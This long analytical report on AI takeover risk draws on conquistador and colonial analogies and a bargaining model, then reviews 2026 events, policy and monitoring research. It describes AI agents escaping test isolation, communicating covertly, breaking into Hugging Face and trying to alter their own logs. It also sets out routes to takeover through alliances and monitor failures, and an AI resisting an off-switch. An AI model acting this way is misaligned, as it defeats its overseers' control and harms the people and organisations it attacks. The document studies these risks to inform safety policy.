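Recognizing the threat tripled a society's chance of survival, from 5% among the 60 that did not see it to 15% among the 40 that did. A historian who studied only famous resisters who lost would miss this, because they would find 34 who saw the threat clearly and conclude that seeing it had not helped. But foresight can greatly improve a society's chances and still seldom save it. If the 60 societies were otherwise like the 40, recognition would have saved only six more of them.

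The records are also uneven. Witbooi's letters happened to survive, while many leaders left no writing at all. Successful foresight may be even harder to find, since a ruler who quietly strengthened his borders and was never attacked has no famous war to be remembered for. The cases of conquest show that recognizing a threat was not enough by itself, but they cannot show how often failing to recognize one was the main problem.

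Ertan and colleagues faced another version of this problem, because only countries colonised by a European power have a date of colonisation. A study of dates alone would leave out the countries that escaped. The researchers therefore estimated the chance of colonisation and its date together, and the effect of early development remained.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three conquests to argue that an AI starting in one laboratory could take over with much smaller advantages than some writers on AI risk assume. Those writers assume it would need to have godlike technology or become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

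Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For his final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up at most about 1% of his army. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war. He promised the emperor peace, then captured him at their meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

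Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with somewhat better technology and more experience of strategy and diplomacy among strangers. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as starting small. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to beat everyone at once. An AI might do the same by advising one group of people in conflicts with others, until the AI was the real ruler. It might need only better software for drones, computer attacks and propaganda.

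The chance to resist can also end long before the worst losses begin, so a society that waits for clear proof of harm may get it too late to respond. Cortés's local allies could probably have destroyed his small force in 1519. By the time Spain broke its treaties with them, the Aztec empire was gone and more Spaniards had arrived. Likewise, the Indian powers could have matched the Company's revenue in 1790 but not in 1817.

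Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He rejects the charge of cherry-picking, arguing that three such conquests from one small region in one generation are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that he had predicted a third example before he found Afonso. But he was looking for successes. After the talk, someone asked about failures, and Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. On that guess, Cortés and Pizarro were two successes in roughly eight to fourteen attempts. Those are poor odds for one expedition, but if many AI systems each had similar odds, at least one would probably succeed.

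Disease is a more serious difficulty. Smallpox struck Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic as well as a civil war. When Matthew Barnett and others raised this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three history books. He notes that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. But Afonso took ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. Disease helped both of the small groups that did bring down empires, so Kokotajlo was probably right to limit his conclusion.

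He is more convincing about the size of the technological gap. Many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. At the same event, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked which technologies someone planning to take over the world should work on. Kokotajlo began to answer that an AI takeover would mostly not be military, and Wentworth replied that he had not asked about AI. Kokotajlo then suggested a rifle with a camera that fires only when it calculates that the bullet will hit.

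Such a rifle could greatly help an army, but other armies could buy or copy it. Menelik's purchases show how quickly a modest advantage in weapons can disappear if sellers compete. An AI with only modest advantages would have to use them before its opponents caught up, or keep finding new ones.

In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that conquest may have a limit, since premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people, and the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, soon broke up. The 60 million figure is too low, as Ming China and Mughal India each had more than 100 million. But distance and disloyal governors did make large empires hard to hold together. AI systems that communicated instantly and shared the same aims would have less trouble with both problems.

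### Rival conquerors

Cortés was in a hurry because he had sailed without permission and another Spaniard could have conquered Mexico before him. The economist James Miller suggests that competing groups of AI systems could face the same pressure. Each would be more likely to win if it waited, but a rival might seize the best data centres first, so one might attack too early and lose. It might also seek human allies to make up for its weakness, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans.

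This gives people some hope of surviving a first attempt, and perhaps of using divide and rule themselves. But no local ruler gained a lasting advantage from the conquistadors' quarrels. Cortés defeated the force that the Spanish governor sent to arrest him and added the survivors to his army. A comment in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* argues that a coalition of AIs and people would eventually drop the people as they contributed less and less. The Company's allies faced the same commitment problem after they helped weaken Mysore.

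Rival groups may also never form. A company can run a million copies of one model, and the copies may all have the same values. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo estimated that one to five companies would each have one to three leading models, so about ten minds would make almost every important decision. If these figures are right, people would have few factions to play off against one another.

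Copies would not automatically agree, however. Those with different tasks or information could still compete, and even systems with the same goal would need a way to share work and check each other's messages. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks AI systems could gradually learn to act together. They could begin with strikes against the companies that employ them, and later pool money and punish systems that refused to contribute. People would have some chance to notice each step.

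### What is different about AI

People design and train AI systems, build the data centres and supply the electricity, whereas no conquered society made its conquerors. The Aztecs could not have prevented Cortés from being born, inspected his plans or cut off his food in Spain. People can choose not to train a more powerful AI system, or can test one before giving it access to money and machinery. They can also put copies of it through the same situation a thousand times, but Moshoeshoe could not test how a British governor would behave once he had power over the Basotho.

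This is a very large advantage, and it makes Cortés a poor guide to the earliest stage of the problem. The subsidiary alliance is a better comparison. Awadh's ruler could have stopped paying for the Company's troops at the start, but they were useful to him, and the longer he paid, the more dangerous it became to stop.

AI is similarly useful to those it may threaten. Companies want it for profit, and governments want it for economic and military strength. The interview summary in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes competition between the United States and China as speeding up development in a way that could end in takeover by AI systems with harmful aims. In MacDonald's terms, AI already has dense ties to powerful people in many countries who are often rivals, and European conquest was easiest under these conditions.

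Inspection also has limits. Goldstein notes that developers train AI systems without specifying how they should solve each problem, and have little insight into the plans that result. A system's exam results do not clearly show how likely it is to win a conflict, and a system that behaves well in testing may do something surprising elsewhere. An AI that planned to harm people would also have a reason to hide its plan until it was too late to resist, as Pizarro hid his plan to capture the emperor.

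AI may also change faster than the threat Menelik faced. He had about five years between discovering Italy's claim and the start of the war, and European rifles changed only moderately in that time. AI capabilities can improve suddenly as developers use more data and computing power, and AI systems can help build better ones. A law that took five years to pass might regulate systems that were long out of date.

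An AI with harmful aims would not necessarily try to take over as soon as it could. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that takeover would be very easy. An AI with only a modest advantage would have to weigh how likely it was to fail and what would happen to it if it did. Kokotajlo's argument suggests that takeover may require less power than people assume, but an AI with so little power would have more reason to wait or cooperate. Cortés took the risk anyway and nearly lost everything when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520.

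### Why a bargain may not last

If both sides could lose a war, they have a reason to make a deal. Goldstein starts from a standard model in which two sides divide a stock of resources worth 1 and war destroys a share *d* of it. If one side's chance of winning is *p*, that side expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and its opponent expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Together they expect only 1 − *d*, so some peaceful division leaves both better off.

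They can still fail to find it if they disagree about *p*. People who think an AI could never resist them would put their own chance of victory at 1 and see no need to bargain. AI systems and people may also analyse the same evidence very differently, and either side might bluff about its strength.

A deal can fail even when both sides agree about the odds, if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose resources are worth 1 now and 1 later, war destroys a tenth of both, and people have a 90% chance of winning now. If the winner of a war now keeps everything that is left, people expect:

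0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 1.62

If they keep the peace instead, they can get at most 1 now. Later, the AI will accept no less than it would expect to get by fighting then, which is its new chance of victory times 0.9.

| AI's later chance of victory | Least the AI will accept later | Most people can get from peace | What people expect from war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 | 1 + 0.73 = 1.73 | 1.62 |
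| 90% | 0.81 | 1 + 0.19 = 1.19 | 1.62 |

Peace can be worth more to people than war if the AI grows slowly, but if it grows quickly, even receiving everything today would not make up for what they expect to lose later. With these invented figures, the deal fails once the AI's later chance of victory passes about 42%. The AI could promise to take less than its strength would allow, and both sides would gain if people believed it, but people could not enforce the promise.

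The most important disputes would be about power itself. An AI that accepted people's demand for an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people would become weaker if they allowed an AI to improve itself, even within limits. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement and suggests capping increases in AI capabilities so that the balance of power would change more slowly.

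The model applies only to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and whose power is broadly similar to theirs. A far stronger system would have little reason to bargain. The model also assumes that the alternative to a deal is war, but at an early stage people could decline to build the next system, which would do them much less harm than fighting it.

Its least realistic assumption may be that humanity acts as one party. The people who expected to lose most from a growing AI might not own it or control its electricity. A company that expected to earn a fortune from the next system before the balance changed would value the deal very differently from everyone else, as the Nizam did when Cornwallis offered him a third of the lands they might take from Tipu.

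## After a warning about AI: who would have to agree to act

A deal to slow AI development would need the consent of a few companies, most of them American, and of the United States and Chinese governments. By December 2026, several people who run those companies had said publicly that they saw the danger, and the two countries' presidents had discussed it, but none of them had agreed to slow down.

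### Who recognises the danger

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that, at the current pace, superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) would arrive within a year.

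These estimates are one expert's judgments, not the output of a model or an experiment. If a takeover next year would require superintelligence, they imply a roughly 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives (0.10 ÷ 0.33), or more if companies race.

Christiano has some influence, since he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view that companies should already be pausing some of their work.

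Others with more direct power have also acknowledged the threat, at least in words. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which nearly 1,400 technology company employees asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signers included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September Amodei said the industry should work more slowly. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports his warning that, without more effort on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months.

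*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November, is harder to read as recognition of a threat. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including safety researchers but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. People could sign because they feared a takeover or because they resented one company's influence over regulation, so the number of signatures does not show how many share that fear.

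### What the evidence supports

The evidence from published experiments is weaker than these warnings might suggest. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies. Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is very costly or impossible. The review also counts cases in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

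The reviewers looked for evidence of eight properties that could lead to loss of control. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They judged six properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception and self-preservation. The two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves without help gave conflicting evidence. The evidence weighed slightly against AI systems having situational awareness, which is knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in.

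A sceptic can fairly cite this review to argue that many alarming demonstrations came from artificial settings. But "weakly plausible" is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of probability, and the review covers only models released up to mid-2025. Better evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to collect responsibly, because nobody should let a system escape to find out whether it would. A government that insists on strong proof could therefore wait until it is too late.

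The verdict on situational awareness already looks out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so a good result is less reassuring.

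Developers commonly use one AI to review another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop it before it does harm. The institute also found that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some are weakening faster than they had expected. If that continues, people could see fewer warning signs from later systems even as those systems become more dangerous.

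### Would understanding be enough?

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to do little until there is a warning shot, an event that makes a future AI catastrophe credible without being that catastrophe. David Krueger disagrees. Common Dreams describes him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risk.

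Krueger argues that politicians have usually been able to wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and there might be no smaller incident beforehand. Leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. He thinks most politicians have not paid attention or have heard misleading accounts, and that both problems can be fixed. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent because governments understood their power before anyone had detonated one.

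This is a strong argument for explaining the danger now, but the nuclear precedent also counts against it. The governments that understood the bomb built it, and the United States began partly because it feared Germany would build one first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on terms and kept building more bombs.

A president who understands what superintelligence could do may conclude that the worst outcome is for a rival to have it. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide because of a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The Herero chief Maharero also understood the danger Germany posed, but signed a treaty with Germany because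 Witbooi's raiders were closer.

People might not learn the right lesson from a disaster either. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any disaster that people survived would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and they might draw conclusions only about weaker systems. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say they had to rush ahead to build better defences.

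Waiting for a warning shot is also somewhat circular. People who say a warning shot would convince them of the danger can dismiss a harmless event as theoretical and a harmful one as an ordinary accident, so nobody can know in advance which event will persuade them.

### When shocks have led to treaties

Past disasters suggest that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement if five conditions are already in place: a trusted institution can bring governments together, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments and industries have something to gain from agreeing, and somebody has a workable solution ready.

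The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened about 140,000 people into leaving their homes but released very little radiation. Other governments studied the accident and improved their training and emergency plans. But they saw it as an American problem, and no treaty followed, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957.

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, radioactive material spread across much of Europe. The Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which already had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted and staff who could draft a treaty. Within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that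 suffer them.

These treaties required fairly little. A government had to warn its neighbours after an accident, but it did not have to close a dangerous reactor or let inspectors into it. That probably helped the treaties be adopted so quickly.

The ozone treaty required much more. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry fought regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. By then the UN Environment Programme had spent years preparing negotiations, and DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits and expected to have substitutes.

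Krueger could reasonably cite this case as support, since governments acted on the measurement of an ozone hole and a forecast of harm, without waiting for a disaster. But the agreement came 13 years after the first warning, and cutting CFCs was never likely to put any country at a military disadvantage.

The five conditions are a rough guide, because they overlap and it is easy to find a list that fits so few cases. Fukushima in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, even though the IAEA was available and the cause was clear.

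A small accident can also leave behind an organisation that becomes useful after a larger one. In response to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded an institute whose members inspected one another's plants, and after Chernobyl, operators around the world copied it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The date comes from that account and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

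| Date in 2026 | What people knew or disclosed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responded to an outage that agents had caused, without grasping its significance; testing later resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an AI agent but did not know whose it was |
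| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly took responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two outside groups published one of 91 pages |

Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen an early sign nearly eight weeks before the company understood what its agents were doing. The information had not reached the people who needed it. The same has happened in many governments with larger warning services.

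The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts but limited the investigation to events from 7–13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems between 13 and 19 July, but the investigation did not cover this. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to help read the transcripts, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

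People disagreed about what the incident meant. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". But Alan Woodward, a security professor, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the system had not gone rogue, because it was given a task and cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in effect that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Both can be right, since a system can take control away from people without hating anyone.

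Different groups could fit the Hugging Face breach to policies they already favoured. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said the incident proved what his company had "long believed", that safety requires openness and wide access to AI for defenders. Some investors dismissed the calls for a slowdown as an attempt by leading companies to write rules in their own favour. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, thought the incident made communication between China and the United States more vital.

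Other warnings followed within days, when Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and in early August, when Meta reported a similar case. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in May in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

That August the UK institute reported that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring, and resumed most of its work around the end of September. The institute could pause without losing much because it sells no models and has no competitors trying to overtake it.

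OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and strengthened its monitoring and test isolation. These are useful changes, but OpenAI chose them itself and still released Astra, the more capable model it had been preparing. According to Platformer, the law did not require it to publish so much detail either. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by late November, AI companies also faced lawsuits over loss of control.

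| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted international institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, after five days |
| Harm across borders | Very little | Severe | Forecast | Very little |
| Aligned interests | Little pressure to agree | Largely | Yes, by 1987 | Only in part |
| Ready solution | National reforms | Duties to warn and help | Production limits | Calls to start planning |
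| Agreement | None | Two treaties in five months | Binding cuts | None by December |

The Hugging Face incident most resembles Three Mile Island because both had a clear cause and limited damage, but AI has no counterpart to the IAEA. The outside investigation may be the most useful result, if companies and governments make such investigations routine and stop letting the company under investigation choose the dates.

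The cause of a more dangerous incident might be unclear. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack, and the public learned which model it was on 21 July because OpenAI disclosed it. Agents had also tried, mostly without success, to alter records of their actions. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano's warning that an AI system could "play off humans with conflicting goals" and leave the public unsure whether to blame AI, the government or a company. This tactic would work best on people who already distrusted one another.

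### Why companies keep going

Anthropic's safety policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the charges that the Center for AI Safety brought against Anthropic in November.

The best argument for the change is that a company that stops alone gives up its lead and its income, while rivals who may be less careful carry on. The world would then face almost the same danger, and a cautious company would have less say in how anyone handles it. A joint pause avoids most of these problems. Amodei's September plan, addressed to governments as well as companies, fits this reasoning.

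Critics can answer that a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. If Anthropic withdraws a pledge once competition gets harder, its rivals have less reason to trust the next one, which also makes a joint pause harder. Anthropic's critics think the company has made this commitment problem worse. They also accuse it of warning the public about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) while presenting it to investors as an advantage, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

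The argument that a careful company does more good by staying ahead depends on how much safer it is than its rivals. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had agents that broke out of tests. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said afterwards that no company had a robust solution. This weakens the case for racing to keep a safer company ahead. But nobody has shown that a pause by Anthropic alone would have slowed anyone else.

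The cost of stopping has also grown. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors who paid that price are counting on years of rapid growth, and a long pause would cost them a lot of money.

Nine days earlier, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Using a forecast to declare the threshold met is a cautious reading of the evidence, but since February, meeting a threshold has no longer committed the company to pause unilaterally.

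Christiano's proposal might be easier for companies to accept. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, he argues, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models and race ahead. Pausing would protect a company's own secrets as well as everyone's safety. Christiano thinks the pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it. He did not say how many people at either company agree with him, and Google, Meta and the Chinese companies could use the time to catch up.

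### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but Brookings calls that meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. A new dialogue was one of the main results of the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for talks led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the first devoted entirely to AI in Donald Trump's second term.

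Xi Jinping came to the White House on 24 September and called for AI to remain under human control. Trump said he meant to leave regulation "exactly where it is". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue their dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other about incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

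The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. They were more specific on trade, with roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions under discussion. Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which gave Beijing a reason to doubt that the two countries were partners.

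On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Human involvement could mean approving a hundred targets a minute or studying a single target for an hour.

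By early December the two governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but no binding limit on what either country could build. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow up. This is a fair warning, though the two countries would still distrust each other even if both had excellent agencies.

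A duty to report incidents is probably the easiest part to turn into a treaty. It resembles the first Chernobyl convention, and neither country would have to give up any capability. But each would have to admit to accidents its rival might never have discovered. Each would also have to notice an accident before it could report it, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

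## After a warning about AI: whether the means to stop it would exist

Suppose the main companies and governments received an accurate warning of an AI takeover, believed it, and wanted to act. They would still need to confirm which systems were dangerous, decide who could order them stopped, and have the legal power to give that order. Then they would have to cut the systems off, keep them from restarting, and repair the damage. By December 2026, people had written plans for most of these steps, but few had faced a real test.

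### Confirming the warning

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how much outsiders could learn from public sources about AI systems escaping human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and intelligence, and listed 12 kinds of evidence. Anyone can collect some of it, including conversations that users publish and records of what institutions buy. But much of the most revealing evidence, such as a company's logs of what its models did, is private. The researchers thought outsiders would have little chance of spotting a system that had spread to other computers, but that a regulator with access to private data would have a good chance.

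The most advanced models mostly run in the data centres of a few cloud companies. Bollinger and colleagues consider these data centres the most reliable place to look for signs of trouble, but the companies that can see the traffic are not the organisations watching for danger. A law requiring the companies to share what they see would fix much of this problem without any new technology. Governments could also station inspectors inside AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

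These findings came out in June 2026, before there was a confirmed incident to test them against. The Hugging Face attack a month later fits them, because the victim could see the break-in but could not tell whose agents were responsible.

AI companies have better information but can still miss the danger. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the AI monitors for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 40 simulated attacks. In ten attempts at each, the monitors caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. They caught the other 12 at least once but not always, so a single check would have caught between 23% and 47% of all the attacks. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the detection rate for real misconduct could be higher or lower.

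People also check AI systems less carefully as those systems prove useful. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted a live system in order to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues use this case to show that problems can begin after release, when most safety testing is over.

### Who would give the order

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework put one team in charge of forecasting catastrophic risks and running safety drills. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi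 Jain.

The two accounts agree that specialists in different groups now do the work. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the change to bring safety, research and model development closer together. That could help, since a safety specialist working beside the developers may hear about a problem sooner. But an emergency could involve hacking and self-improvement at once, and somebody would need to see both and have practised giving the order to stop.

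The problem is wider than OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading companies sometimes left unclear who had the authority to decide. Some frameworks also lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

OpenAI has since adopted a better rule for urgent cases. According to Axios, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. They don't have to prove the danger is real first. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it made this claim.

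Governments would need similar rules. Somani, Friedman and colleagues called for comprehensive emergency protocols in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND. A second RAND report that year, by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, outlined the institutions a government would need before it could respond.

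### Legal power to stop a model

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But keeping a model off the European market would not stop it from running in California. The Next Web also reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts companies' internal tests outside the law's scope.

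Safeguards that covered only public releases would leave a serious gap, because a dangerous system could cause harm before anyone released it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

The United States relies mainly on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies were to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so developers might already be using a model before officials saw it. Officials had not clearly defined which models counted as "state-of-the-art" or as national security risks.

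The U.S. government can also improvise with existing powers. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But export law governs who may receive a technology, so it is an awkward basis for ordering an American company to stop running a model on its own computers.

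The bill in that headline, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies with large AI businesses to be able to shut down their most expensive models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it. A company could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to court.

The secretary could give such an order only after an incident. The bill defines an incident broadly enough to allow action before anyone is hurt, since the definition includes an AI system interfering with a shutdown order or hiding its actions from a monitor. But even an accurate forecast would not count. Behaviour during structured testing would not count either, so a company might dispute whether the bill covered an attack that began in a test, as the Hugging Face one did. The bill applies to companies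 that sell access to their models, and it is unclear whether it would cover a new model that a company used only for its own research.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. In August 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year, or $110 million a day, so the maximum fine would have been about 18% of its daily revenue. A company that cared only about money might pay the fine and keep the model running, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

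In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government have legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose catastrophic risks, with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The plan listed loss of control as one of four risks.

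In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill set a higher bar, letting the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring a court's approval makes it harder for a president to punish a company he dislikes. But an early warning is useful because the danger is still some way off, and requiring the risk to be "imminent" might force officials to wait until they had little time left. A law could instead allow a short emergency pause that a court reviews afterwards.

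Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks another proposal, the Great American AI Act, is the best federal plan so far for the safety of advanced AI, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Some of the few binding duties in the United States come from the states, including California's requirement that developers report incidents involving loss of control.

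### Containing an accident or an adversary

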